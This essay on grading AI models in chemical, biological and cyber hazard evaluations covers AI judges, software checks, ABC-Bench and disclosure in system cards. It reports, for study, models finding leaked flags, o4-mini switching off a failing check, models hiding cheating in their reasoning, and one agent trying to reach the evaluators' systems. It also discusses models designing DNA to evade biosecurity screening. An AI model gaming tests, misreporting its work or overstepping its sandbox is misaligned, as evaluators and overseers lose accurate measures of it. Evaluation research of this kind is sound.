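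Each newly tested model needs new expert grades, but a small batch can reveal a large change in the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge used to pass 90% of correct answers, and experts identify 20 correct answers from the new model. The evaluator could decide in advance to stop using the old error rates if the judge passes 14 or fewer of the 20. If the judge now passes 60% of the new model's correct answers, this rule would detect the change 87% of the time. If it still passes 90%, the rule would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. Experts would need to grade about 40 answers to find 20 correct ones if the new model is right half the time, and more if it is right less often.

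## What do chemistry, biology and security software checks add to an AI judge?

Expert grades are expensive, and evaluators need new ones for every model. A software check, a program that tests one property of an answer, costs almost nothing to rerun. It also makes different mistakes from an AI judge. The judge may share the tested model's misconceptions because both were trained on the same cookbooks, whereas a program that adds up masses isn't trained on text and can't pick up misconceptions that way, although its programmer may have built in others.

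Evaluators can use software for questions that have a definite answer, such as whether the quantities in a recipe add up, and an AI judge for the rest, such as whether the advice makes sense.

How much software checks help depends on how many faults they can detect. Suppose an AI judge grades 100 faulty answers, 40 with a wrong quantity and 60 with bad advice, and passes 20% of each kind, or 8 with a wrong quantity and 12 with bad advice. Adding a perfect check on quantities would catch the 8 but still let through the 12 with bad advice.

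### What a pass establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular structure | The bonds between the atoms obey the program's rules | Whether anyone can make the molecule, and whether it does what the answer claims |
| Mass balance | The products weigh as much as the ingredients | Whether the reaction happens at all |
| DNA sequence | On paper, the designed pieces join up and match the target | Whether they would join in a test tube and work in a cell |
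| Security sandbox | The code ran and reached its goal in this setup | How it reached the goal, and whether it would work elsewhere |

A structure checker mostly counts bonds. Carbon normally forms four, so the program rejects a drawing in which a carbon atom has five. Some real compounds, such as those with a metal atom between two carbon rings, don't fit the counting rules, and a strict checker may reject them too. A security sandbox is an isolated computer system where an AI agent can attack a practice target without harming anyone.

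Programs also need their input in a fixed form. If the answer is ordinary prose, the evaluator has to extract the quantities first, perhaps with another language model. That model may correct a wrong figure as it copies it, and the check will pass a number that the answer never gave. The evaluator can avoid this by asking the tested model for a table or a script, but a capable model may fail because of a formatting error.

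### Two chemistry examples

Suppose we ask the tested model what 84 grams of baking soda produce when they react fully with vinegar containing 60 grams of acetic acid. It answers, "Both ingredients contain carbon, so each contributes one molecule of carbon dioxide. The reaction therefore releases 88 grams of gas and leaves 82 grams of sodium acetate and 18 grams of water."

The answer names the right products and gives a reason for its figure, so a judge without a reference answer may well pass it. A mass balance shows the error immediately, because 144 grams of ingredients can't turn into 188 grams of products. The carbon dioxide comes only from the baking soda, and the correct amount is 44 grams.

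The same check would pass some false answers. An answer might state that stirring sodium acetate, water and carbon dioxide together turns them back into baking soda and acetic acid. The masses balance, but the reaction doesn't run in that direction in a kitchen.

A rigid check can also fail a correct answer. Suppose the task is to make one litre of a cleaning solution that contains 106 grams of sodium carbonate, and the program looks for "106 grams" in the list of ingredients. The tested model instead uses 286 grams of washing soda crystals and tops up with water to one litre. The crystals have water bound inside them, so this amount contains 106 grams of sodium carbonate and 180 grams of water. The solution is correct, but the program fails the answer because "106 grams" isn't in the list.

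A better program would calculate how much sodium carbonate ends up in the solution, whichever form the model chose. Its programmer would have to know about the crystals in advance, just as a rubric writer has to anticipate other valid routes.

### Gate, evidence or audit

An evaluator can use the software as a gate, running it first and sending the judge only the answers that pass. The gate would block the false claim about carbon dioxide, so its confident explanation could not earn points. But it would also block the washing soda answer, and nobody would learn that the answer was right. A gate therefore suits checks that almost never reject a valid answer.

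Another option is to show the judge the software's result as evidence. A judge shown that the program expected 106 grams and found 286 can read the explanation about the crystals and award the points. But it might also accept the false explanation for the extra carbon dioxide. Giving the judge the calculation, "144 grams in, 188 grams out", rather than the word "failed" may help, because the explanation then has to account for the 44 extra grams. Judges may also give the software's result too much weight. In the anchoring experiment, even a random number in the prompt affected their scores.

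In an audit, the judge grades every answer without seeing the software's results, and the evaluator compares the two afterwards. Suppose the judge passes 60 answers and the software finds that the masses don't balance in 12 of them. If the software is right, at least a fifth of the answers the judge passed contain an error. An audit can cover every answer instead of a small sample, so it can quickly reveal that the judge has become less accurate on a new model. But it measures the judge only on what the software can test. A judge that is good at spotting wrong masses may still miss bad advice, so the evaluator still needs an expert-graded sample.

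No published work seems to compare these three arrangements on hazardous answers. The choice probably depends on which error matters more, since a gate rejects valid but unusual answers, while a judge that can overrule the software may accept false but persuasive ones.

### The DNA screening test

SecureBio's "DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion" test, which Anthropic uses, shows how hard it can be to interpret a score when software does all the grading. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. The test measures whether a model can design pieces of DNA that would get past this screening and still assemble as intended.

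A program scores each design against five criteria. According to Anthropic, two of them relate to whether a company could make the pieces and whether the pieces would escape screening, and every model in its comparison got top marks on both. The other three measure how well the pieces assemble into something with the intended biological function, and the models' scores differed on these.

Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of the ten targets, and only once. That is far below the "low concern" level, which requires meeting them for all ten targets with at least one method. The "high concern" level requires meeting them for all ten with every method. Anthropic concluded that the models it tested can design DNA that gets past some kinds of screening but can't do the whole task reliably.

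The "low concern" rule is very sensitive to errors in the scoring program, because a model has to pass 50 separate checks. Suppose all of a model's designs would work, but each check wrongly rejects 1% of valid designs. If these errors are independent and the model gets one attempt per target, it reaches "low concern" only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. If each check wrongly rejects 5%, the figure drops to 8%. Extra attempts would help with random errors, but a program that can't handle a valid approach will probably reject it every time.

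Requiring a design to meet all five criteria gives some protection against faulty designs, since a faulty one would have to pass several checks at once, but it doesn't help with a fault that no criterion measures. Anthropic acknowledges that errors can occur in both directions. The score could therefore be too high or too low, so a developer can't treat it as an upper or lower limit on the model's ability.

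Anthropic intends to drop the test from future system cards. It is increasingly concerned that the results are not a meaningful guide to whether the designs would work in a living system, and it reported the Mythos 5.1 result only for completeness.

An AI judge could have read the model's reasoning for each design that narrowly failed and picked out unusual approaches for an expert to review. But neither the judge nor the expert could be sure that a design would work without building it, and no responsible evaluator would build a dangerous one. Evaluators could instead test the program on harmless DNA designed by the same model. They could build some of the designs that pass and some that fail, and check which ones work. This would let them estimate the program's error rates on dangerous designs, as long as the harmless ones raise the same difficulties.

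### ABC-Bench

In June 2026, SecureBio researchers and a colleague at the company Active Site published *ABC-Bench*, a set of three biosecurity tests graded by programs (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026). They recommend scoring biosecurity tests by algorithm where possible, because they consider human and model grading subjective and hard to reproduce.

In the first task, "Fragment Design", an AI agent must design short pieces of DNA that a company could make and that join into a longer target. In "Screening Evasion", the pieces must also get past screening. In "Liquid Handling Robot", the agent writes a script for a laboratory robot that mixes and heats the ingredients needed to join pieces of DNA. A simulator shows whether the script runs, and the scoring program checks whether it uses the right ingredients, volumes and heating steps.

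Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. They paid biologists $200 per task to attempt the same work without AI. The biologists had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work with DNA and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in total. The table shows the average scores of the biologists and four of the models, where 1 is a perfect score.

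| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | Refused every time | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused more than half) | Refused every time | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Every model that gave enough answers to be scored beat the median expert. The models did worst on Screening Evasion, which has no published method to follow. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models apply established methods well but are weaker at solving new problems.

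The scores don't measure how much more biology the models know than the experts, because the tasks reward programming skill. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally design DNA pieces with a dedicated tool or by hand, not by writing a program. Several experts lost points through coding errors, even after the team corrected simple typos. The average also hides wide differences. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on Fragment Design put it only at the 92nd percentile, which implies that one of the twelve experts also scored perfectly.

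Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the averages, which further complicates the comparison. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score therefore covers fewer than half of its attempts. The questions a model agrees to answer may also be easier or less suspicious than those it refuses.

ABC-Bench also gives partial credit for each criterion an answer meets, so its Screening Evasion scores can't be compared with Mythos 5.1's result of one target out of ten. With five equally weighted criteria, a design that meets four scores 0.8 under partial credit and 0 under Anthropic's all-or-nothing rule. If the unmet criterion is that the pieces join up, the design is useless and 0.8 is far too high. But partial credit shows progress that an all-or-nothing rule doesn't show until a model meets every criterion.

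The expert time produced a baseline that evaluators can reuse, since the programs can grade any later model without more expert work. To check that the programs measured the right thing, the team also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, an older model, wrote scripts that a robot used to join harmless DNA from a commercial kit. All three attempts worked, and the team confirmed the results by sequencing the DNA.

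The laboratory runs went better than the simulated ones. Many scripts at first contained errors, such as the wrong name for a plastic plate, but the model fixed them after a person passed on the error message. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model didn't always check its work in the simulated task, although it had access to the simulator. A check that rejects any script with an error would have failed scripts that needed only one correction.

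Three successes are encouraging but too few to show that the method is reliable. The trial also used a different robot from the one in the test, and a person set up the materials and told the model where they were. The trial supports the scoring of the robot task more than the scoring of the two design tasks, which had no laboratory trial.

### Reading cyber transcripts after the score

In cybersecurity tests, a program checks whether the agent has found a hidden string of characters, called a flag, or caused a particular effect on a practice server. But the agent may pass this check without showing the skill the test was meant to measure. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, therefore has language models read the transcript of the agent's messages, commands and results.

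CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the procedure. Three reviewer models each receive:

- a rubric of known kinds of cheating on that test, with examples of what counts and what doesn't
- the transcript
- the automatic score
- the intended solution

Each reviewer reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person can look them up. CAISI counts a case in its results if the average confidence is at least 5. If one reviewer notices a subtle trick and gives it 9 but the other two give it 2, the average is 4.3 and CAISI doesn't count the case.

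Here, a judge audits the software and also receives its result as evidence. CAISI gave the reviewers the automatic score because they struggled to tell from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Giving them the intended solution also greatly reduced false alarms on flag-finding tasks. Anchoring on the score is less of a danger here than in ordinary grading, because the reviewers have to work out how the agent succeeded, which the score doesn't show.

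CAISI reduced false alarms by improving its rules. It began with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged anything suspicious, such as every internet search. People then read the flagged cases and tightened the rubric. Where the reviewers disagreed, CAISI looked for unclear rules. It also found that some of its instructions to the tested agents were too strict. One banned looking up any additional information about a software flaw, although human researchers would normally read the program's source code.

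The review found several runs that had passed without the intended solution. In CAISI's examples, GPT-5 three times found flags in online write-ups of old hacking competitions, and o3 did so once. On a benchmark of 498 software repairs, o4-mini passed the automatic tests on five tasks without properly fixing the problem. In one case, it switched off the failing check. On a third benchmark, several models caused the required effect on the server without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit.

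Human reviewers confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, but they may have missed others. CAISI describes successful cheating as relatively rare on most of its tests. Cheating on five of 498 tasks would change a score by one percentage point. But the server test had 15 tasks, and several models found unintended solutions to at least three of them, which could add 20 points to a model's score.

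Newer models still try to cheat. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested did so in some cyber tasks, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI used a model to monitor the transcripts and checked that model against examples people had found by hand. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. AISI also reads transcripts manually before publishing capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating that has inflated them.

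Asking the tested model about cheating is not a good substitute for these checks. Models did not consistently report their cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often took the forbidden action without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

Where rule-breaking is common, CAISI suggests adding a judge that automatically marks those runs as failures. The judge runs after the software check. This is fair when the aim is to compare models on the intended skill, but in a hazard test it can discard useful evidence. For example, AISI once misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The agent wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. A score of zero would have been correct for the task but very misleading about the agent. Evaluators should record the broken rule and the ability it revealed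 separately from the score.

Evaluators can also close loopholes before the test. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits internet access in its cyber tests to software installation and a list of approved websites. It also suggests extra scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about. But a real attacker would have internet access, and CAISI acknowledges that allowing full access may be the most realistic way to measure what a model can do.

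### The parts of a hazard that no program checks

The automated tests don't cover most of the weaknesses that led Anthropic to place Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic pointed to weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. People found these weaknesses by working with the model. Mowshowitz quotes a similar finding from the Mythos 5.2 system card, which describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that is only superficially relevant. A program can confirm that a cited paper exists, but not that it supports the plan.

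Neither a program nor an AI judge can check unwritten skill, because that skill isn't in the answer. The robot task in ABC-Bench partly avoids this problem, since the robot's movements have to be written as code. But a person still had to prepare the robot and its materials, and Liu and colleagues say the benchmark's most important limitation is its focus on work that an agent can do by writing code.

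Scale-up causes a different problem, because the process can fail even when the calculation is correct. The baking soda reaction balances with 84 grams or 84 kilograms, but the small batch releases about 24 litres of gas and the large one about 24,000. A mass balance doesn't show whether the container can hold the foam. An engineer could write a program to check that too, but would first have to realise that foam was the problem.

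Judging a whole plan is the hardest part to automate. Anthropic had some of its staff with science backgrounds try to design a new or enhanced agent with Mythos 5.1's help. The model contributed a great deal to the design, but the plans were only marginally feasible, with large gaps in the laboratory procedures and practical arrangements. Software could have checked many of the individual calculations without revealing those gaps, because it tests only what a plan contains.

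The outside assessment *Review of the CB risk determination* urges developers and independent groups to build new automated tests aimed at the main obstacles to making chemical and biological weapons. It notes that Anthropic appears to have introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 28, 2026. Automated tests may work for some kinds of judgment. For example, experts could plant a serious flaw in a harmless plan, such as a missing step or a container that is too small, and a simple check could record whether the model identifies it. This would give part of the judgment a definite answer, but only for the flaws that experts think to plant.

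## What do AI developers disclose about model-graded results, and who can check them?

Anyone who has the scoring program and a model's answers can rerun a software check. A grade from an AI judge is harder to check because that requires knowing which model graded, what prompt it received and how well its grades agree with experts' grades. Often only the developer has this information, and most outsiders see only the result in the system card. If a developer reports a score of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80 and doesn't describe the grader, readers can't tell whether another reasonable grader would have given 0.75 or 0.90.

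### What a reader needs to know about the judge

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the proposed reporting standard, comes mainly from researchers at GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, and three of them apply when a model grades open-ended answers.

The developer should name the grading model and describe any changes made to it. In RAND's comparison, one judge's error was more than twice another's with the same rubric, so the choice of judge can matter a great deal. Readers can also use the name to check whether the judge comes from the same family as the tested model. In the standard's example of good reporting, the judge was trained on 2,847 expert-graded questions and answers, none from the test itself, and had access to a database of laboratory protocols.

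The developer should also describe the judge's rubric and instructions. Full credit requires a sample prompt, which can be partly redacted, and a statement of whether the final scores combine several gradings and, if so, how. In the standard's example, the judge compares each step in an answer with the most similar step in an expert reference and awards a point if the two match in content and level of detail. The evaluator then takes the median of five gradings.

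Publishing a prompt lets outsiders find faults in it. The example prompt would deny points to a valid protocol that takes a different route from the reference. The judge also gives a point for each matching step in the answer, so an answer that splits one correct step into three could earn three points. These flaws are in a sample prompt from a carefully reviewed standard, so unpublished prompts may have flaws too.

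Finally, the developer should state whether it compared the judge with human experts, compared it with another AI judge, or made no comparison. If it used experts, readers need to know how many there were, their qualifications, how closely they agreed with the judge, and whether they graded all the answers or a sample. In the standard's example, three microbiologists with doctorates grade a random sample of 192 of the 1,920 answers, and their scores have an average rank correlation of about 0.8 with the judge's.

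That figure would not help much near a threshold. The judge in *FUSE* ranked the defence dialogues about that well, yet on average scored them more than 20 points higher than the experts did. A developer could follow the example exactly and still not disclose a gap like this.

Under the standard, a developer can also get full credit without any comparison if it says so and briefly explains why. The standard rates the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a card that meets every criterion may still describe a poor grader, though readers would have the information to notice.

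The standard lets developers withhold hazardous details. They can black out sensitive parts of a sample question and answer, and indicate roughly how long the missing passages are so that readers can see how much detail the test demands. If some information is too sensitive to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, and confirm this in the card. That body then provides a statement about the information, and the developer loses no credit for the omission.

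### How three reports from 2025 measured up

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. The team chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available.

For most tests, two analysts checked each criterion separately, then all three researchers settled any differences. The researchers also invited the companies to challenge the findings. All three had helped write the standard, and they accept that others might reasonably score some items differently.

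At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria in the comparison. Another eight were partly met at best, and no report met the remaining seven. Individual tests did worse than this combined figure suggests:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3, open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
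| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how the evaluators tried to get the best performance from the model, or specified what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Mowshowitz's complaint about the CB-2 threshold for Mythos 5.2 concerns an omission much like the last one.

Results on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test show why scoring details matter. OpenAI had o3 and its predecessor, o1, choose a single correct option for each question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested the two models with its recommended method, which requires a model to identify every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden o3's improvement over o1.

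SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored it. OpenAI stated which format it used, but Reed and colleagues argue that it should also have explained how that choice could affect the results. OpenAI explained this well for another test, whose multiple-choice questions it had made open-ended.

A score can also be hard to interpret without a comparison to human experts. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did, so that comparison favors the model.

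### What the newest system cards disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 both appeared in September 2026. Each describes biological tests that require long or open-ended answers. The table compares what the companies disclose about grading those tests with what Google DeepMind disclosed in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report.

| | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1, two long virology tasks | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, two open-ended troubleshooting tests | Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro, chemical and biological tests |
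|---|---|---|---|
| Which model graded, and how was it modified? | Not stated | Not stated | No judge needed for multiple-choice tests |
| What instructions did it have? | Not stated; refers readers to earlier cards | Not stated | Not applicable |
| Did anyone compare it with human graders? | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable |
| What is the score compared with? | A fixed mark of 0.80 | The 80th percentile of experts | Earlier Gemini models |

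"Not stated" does not mean that an AI judge did the grading. People, software or a mixture could have graded these tests.

The Google DeepMind column describes an older report because Reed and colleagues examined it in detail, and the company's later reports may disclose more. One of them, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation.

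The companies disclose more when they can compare an answer with a measurement. Anthropic names Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, as the grader for a test in which models predict how RNA sequences will perform and design new ones. Dyno used the same rubric it had applied to 57 human participants. For its newest tests of biological design, OpenAI names the formula that compares a model's predictions with unpublished laboratory results. Readers can understand such scores without knowing a judge's opinions.

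OpenAI's description of one open-ended test doesn't let readers determine why GPT-6 Astra fell short on it. The test asks about errors in published laboratory protocols. It is one of four that OpenAI uses to decide whether a model could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and the only one on which Astra fell short. Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as successes, against a threshold of 54%. It may be weak at this kind of troubleshooting, or a rigid rubric may have rejected some valid repairs.

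The threshold comes from the answers of 19 scientists with doctorates, but OpenAI doesn't state who or what graded those answers. The comparison would be unfair if a stricter grader scored Astra than scored the scientists. Even using a single AI judge for both could be unfair if it rewarded the way models write. The other open-ended test's threshold is the 80th percentile of only 12 experts' scores, which is roughly the third-best score, so a few harsh or generous grades could shift it.

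An automated step can affect even a multiple-choice result. OpenAI uses classifiers it calls probes to detect refusals, which it counts as successes to estimate the most a model might be able to do. On 60 questions about hands-on knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold. Those scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. If the probes had mistaken seven wrong answers for refusals, the corrected score would be 78%, below the threshold. OpenAI doesn't give an error rate for the probes in its account of the test, but it reports both scores, so readers can see how much the probes affect the result.

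Astra passed only two of the four thresholds before this adjustment and three afterwards, but OpenAI treated it as highly capable in biology as a precaution. OpenAI also warns that two of the tests may now be too easy to be informative.

### A score of 0.81 against a mark of 0.80

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks. Both scores exceeded Anthropic's threshold for notable capability, the lower one by 0.01.

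According to Anthropic, the tasks test the end-to-end design of complex processes for acquiring a pathogen, and SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped to develop them. But Anthropic doesn't name a grader in the Mythos 5.1 card and instead refers to detailed descriptions in its earlier system cards. That would not satisfy *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which counts only information in the same document as the result. Readers also can't tell from a cross-reference whether the grader is still the same.

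The missing information affects the two scores very differently. If the grader's scores were on average 0.03 too high, the corrected scores would be 0.78 and 0.84, and the model would pass only one task. If they were too high by as much as the 18.4 points in *FUSE*'s harm test, it would pass neither. If the grader was too harsh, the model passed both tasks by a wider margin than reported. Nothing in the card shows whether any error made the scores too high or too low.

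Anthropic's card shows how easily a score can move by more than 0.01. The company updated its version of SecureBio's virology test to control how much newer models reason. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Their ranking reversed, even though the questions are multiple-choice and need no AI judge. Anthropic reasonably treats these differences as too small to matter, and a lead of 0.01 on a long task with an undisclosed grader deserves no more weight.

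Anthropic mentions 95% confidence intervals, which reflect random variation, for the virology questions and the DNA screening test, but none for the long tasks. An interval of, say, 0.78 to 0.84 around the first score would still not account for any consistent error by the grader.

In this case, the first score probably made no difference to the safeguards. Anthropic was already treating earlier models as CB-1 models, and concluded only that Mythos 5.1's capabilities "may cross" that threshold. It says it may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching protections are in place. The same one-point margin would matter much more to a company deciding whether to introduce those protections for the first time.

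The fixed mark also needs an explanation. For the multiple-choice virology test, Anthropic and OpenAI both base their marks on SecureBio's published results from 36 experts. Anthropic uses the experts' average, 22.1%, and OpenAI uses 31%, an estimate of their 80th percentile. Readers can see what each of these marks represents, but the Mythos 5.1 card doesn't explain why the mark for the long tasks is 0.80. Without that explanation, they can't tell whether a score of 0.79 would represent an expert's work or a competent student's.

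### What outsiders have been able to check

SecureBio's results for o3 and o1 show how useful it can be for a test's makers to run it themselves, but they can check only the models they have access to. Anthropic took several of Mythos 5.1's scores from a version without the usual safeguards, so someone who tested the public version could get a much lower score even if Anthropic's figure was correct.

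SecureBio helped develop all three automated tests that Anthropic used for the CB-1 threshold, and two of its researchers co-wrote the reporting standard. It is well placed to notice when a developer misuses one of its tests, but it is less independent in judging whether those tests are good, so a different group should check its rubrics.

The outside review that accepted Anthropic's CB-2 conclusion for Mythos 5.1 relied on public evidence. It described Anthropic's failure to ask third parties to check this finding as highly concerning. Anthropic had given outside groups access to a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as those from models acting autonomously, but had disclosed no similar assessment for chemical and biological risks.

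Outsiders contributed some of the evidence, so this objection is about the company's overall conclusion. Independent experts graded the crop-protection exercise, and Dyno graded the RNA designs. But a grader who scores five plans doesn't see how the company weighs those scores against the other evidence, and so can't confirm that the conclusion follows.

The reviewers' other main criticism was that the RNA test might understate the model's ability, because they estimated that people had received 2 to 10 times more resources. Anthropic had disclosed that models got one million tokens and a two-hour limit on tool use, while people were told to spend at most two to three hours. The reviewers priced a million tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates, the people's time would cost 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, so the reviewers' estimate was, if anything,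 cautious. However, cost is a rough measure of effort, since a model can read and write far more than a person in the same time. Readers can debate this comparison only because Anthropic published the budgets, and they lack the detail to debate how the long virology tasks were graded.

The reviewers wanted an assessor to have all the non-public data behind the decision, be able to ask follow-up questions, and then publish its own conclusion. They cited a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's recent risk reports as a description of this kind of review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as a group, also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. That review may catch mistakes in the argument, but it is not an outside review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

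A new commitment may lead to more outside checking. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start before they have those standards to audit against.

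An audit of internal controls could also miss grading problems. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every planned test, stored the results safely and got the right person's approval without reading any of the answers. To check a model-graded score, the auditor would need access to the judge's prompt, permission to regrade a sample of answers, and specialists who can grade them.

### Why developers withhold rubrics and prompts

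The strongest reason for secrecy is that a rubric for a hazardous task may amount to instructions, since a rubric that awards points for each correct step has to state those steps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts this reason, along with the protection of proprietary methods.

Publication can also spoil a test, because new models may learn the answers during training. Publishing the grading rubric could be just as damaging. OpenAI describes its questions on hands-on knowledge as uncontaminated because it created them privately with a partner and never published them. Anthropic likewise relies on Dyno's sequences being unpublished.

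Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may also have left the gaps in the 2025 reports to protect commercially valuable methods or avoid helping attackers. They still see room for partial disclosure. For example, publishing one example question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test.

These reasons apply to some details much more than to others.

| Detail | Reason to withhold it | What the developer could still publish |
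|---|---|---|
| Judge's name and version | Possibly commercial, if the model is unreleased | The name, or its relation to the tested model |
| Agreement with experts | No obvious hazard | The correlation, offset, number of experts and size of the sample |
| Judge's prompt | It may include the rubric and help someone game the test | The general instructions, with the question and rubric removed |
| Rubric | It may list the steps of a hazardous procedure | The number of items, their weights and who wrote them |
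| Graded answers | They may contain usable instructions | One example with the hazardous parts removed |

If the sugar solution from the earlier example were hazardous, a developer could still disclose that two of the rubric's five items carry 10 of its 15 points, and that experts had disagreed with the judge most often on one of those two. Readers would learn where the grading may be unreliable without learning how to make the solution.

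Developers often prepare system cards under tight deadlines, but the effort required is a weak excuse for leaving out such basic facts. The standard's team wrote sample answers and found that many items need only a few sentences. Comparing a judge with experts takes real work, but a developer that hasn't done it can easily say so.

### What a confidential review can and cannot replace

A confidential reviewer can check what a developer can't publish. The reviewer can read the full rubric, look for valid approaches it would reject, and compare the judge's grades with experts' grades of the same hazardous answers. The reviewer can also confirm that the published score matches the company's records.

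The closer a score is to the mark, the more attempts experts have to regrade. In *FUSE*'s harm test, the judge's errors varied around its offset by about 16 points. If the grader's errors on Mythos 5.1's virology tasks varied as much, and each attempt was independent, experts would have to regrade about 980 attempts to estimate the grader's offset to within 0.01, the model's lead on the first task, where it scored 0.81. They would have to regrade only about 20 to estimate the offset to within 0.07, the model's lead on the second task, where it scored 0.87. A reviewer could therefore give useful assurance about the second score in a few days, but should probably report the first as too close to call.

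The review's value to everyone else depends on how specific the public statement is. "An independent expert reviewed the grading materials" could mean that the expert only read the rubric. A more useful statement might be: "Three virologists regraded 60 answers without seeing the original scores, and their scores were 0.06 lower on average." This reveals nothing hazardous and lets readers correct the result themselves. The developer should also disclose who paid the reviewer, whether the reviewer helped create the test, and what the developer declined to share.

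Even a thorough confidential review can't replace wider scrutiny. A small team may overlook a loophole that one of a thousand readers would find, and other researchers can't build on methods they never see. Confidential review also can't settle disagreements about how a developer should respond to a score. Readers need the developer's thresholds and reasoning to judge that, and these seldom contain hazardous details. Thresholds can also change, so anyone comparing decisions over time has to know which version applied. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, for example, lists an updated threshold for new chemical and biological weapons among the changes since the previous edition.

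A review also has to cover how the test was run. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a health test, because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly. A reviewer who read only the rubric and the judge's prompt could have missed the error.

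## Does AI help raise the limit of expert grading or only move it?

A confidential reviewer who regrades hazardous answers faces the same grading limit as the original graders. AI might help with that too, by listing an answer's possible faults, looking up sources, or pointing to the passages that need attention.

AI help raises the limit if it lets experts correctly grade answers they would have misgraded alone. It only moves the limit if their verdicts now depend on something else they can't check, which could be the rubric, the reference answer, the AI's critique, or the AI's choice of what to flag.

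### One hard answer, four kinds of help

Suppose the tested model writes a twelve-page plan for a wedding cake with pulled-sugar flowers, to be served outdoors on a hot day. On page 3, the baker attaches the flowers the evening before. On page 9, the cake spends the night in a refrigerator to keep the buttercream firm. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they ruin the cake, because pulled sugar absorbs moisture in a damp refrigerator and the flowers will collapse by morning. A pastry chef who grades the plan alone doesn't connect the two pages and passes it. With an AI's help, she correctly fails it. Whether the help has raised the limit of her grading depends on how she reached that verdict.

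The AI's help might be a rubric item that requires the baker to add the pulled-sugar flowers after the cake leaves the refrigerator. If reading the item reminds the chef that damp air damages sugar, she can confirm the fault from experience. If she has never worked with pulled sugar, she can only check whether the plan follows the item, and she would fail the plan just as confidently if the item were wrong.

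A reference answer might have the baker carry the flowers to the party in a sealed box. The chef can see that the tested model's plan differs, but she needs her own knowledge of sugar to tell whether the difference is a fault.

An AI critic might write that the flowers will soften overnight, and the chef can check this by leaving one in a refrigerator until the next day. But if the critic objects that vibrations in the van will split the buttercream after 50 minutes, the chef may have no way to check, and she could fail a good plan because the objection sounds expert.

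The critic might also mark four of the twelve pages for her attention. If she reads only those, and pages 3 and 9 aren't among them, she will pass the plan because of the critic's choice of pages, which she had no chance to examine.

Relying on something one can't check is sometimes reasonable. The chef trusts her thermometer because other people have tested it, and she might trust a sugar specialist's rubric for similar reasons. But the specialist's knowledge then limits how well she can grade, so the evaluator has to test both the rubric and the chef.

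### The case that the ceiling rises

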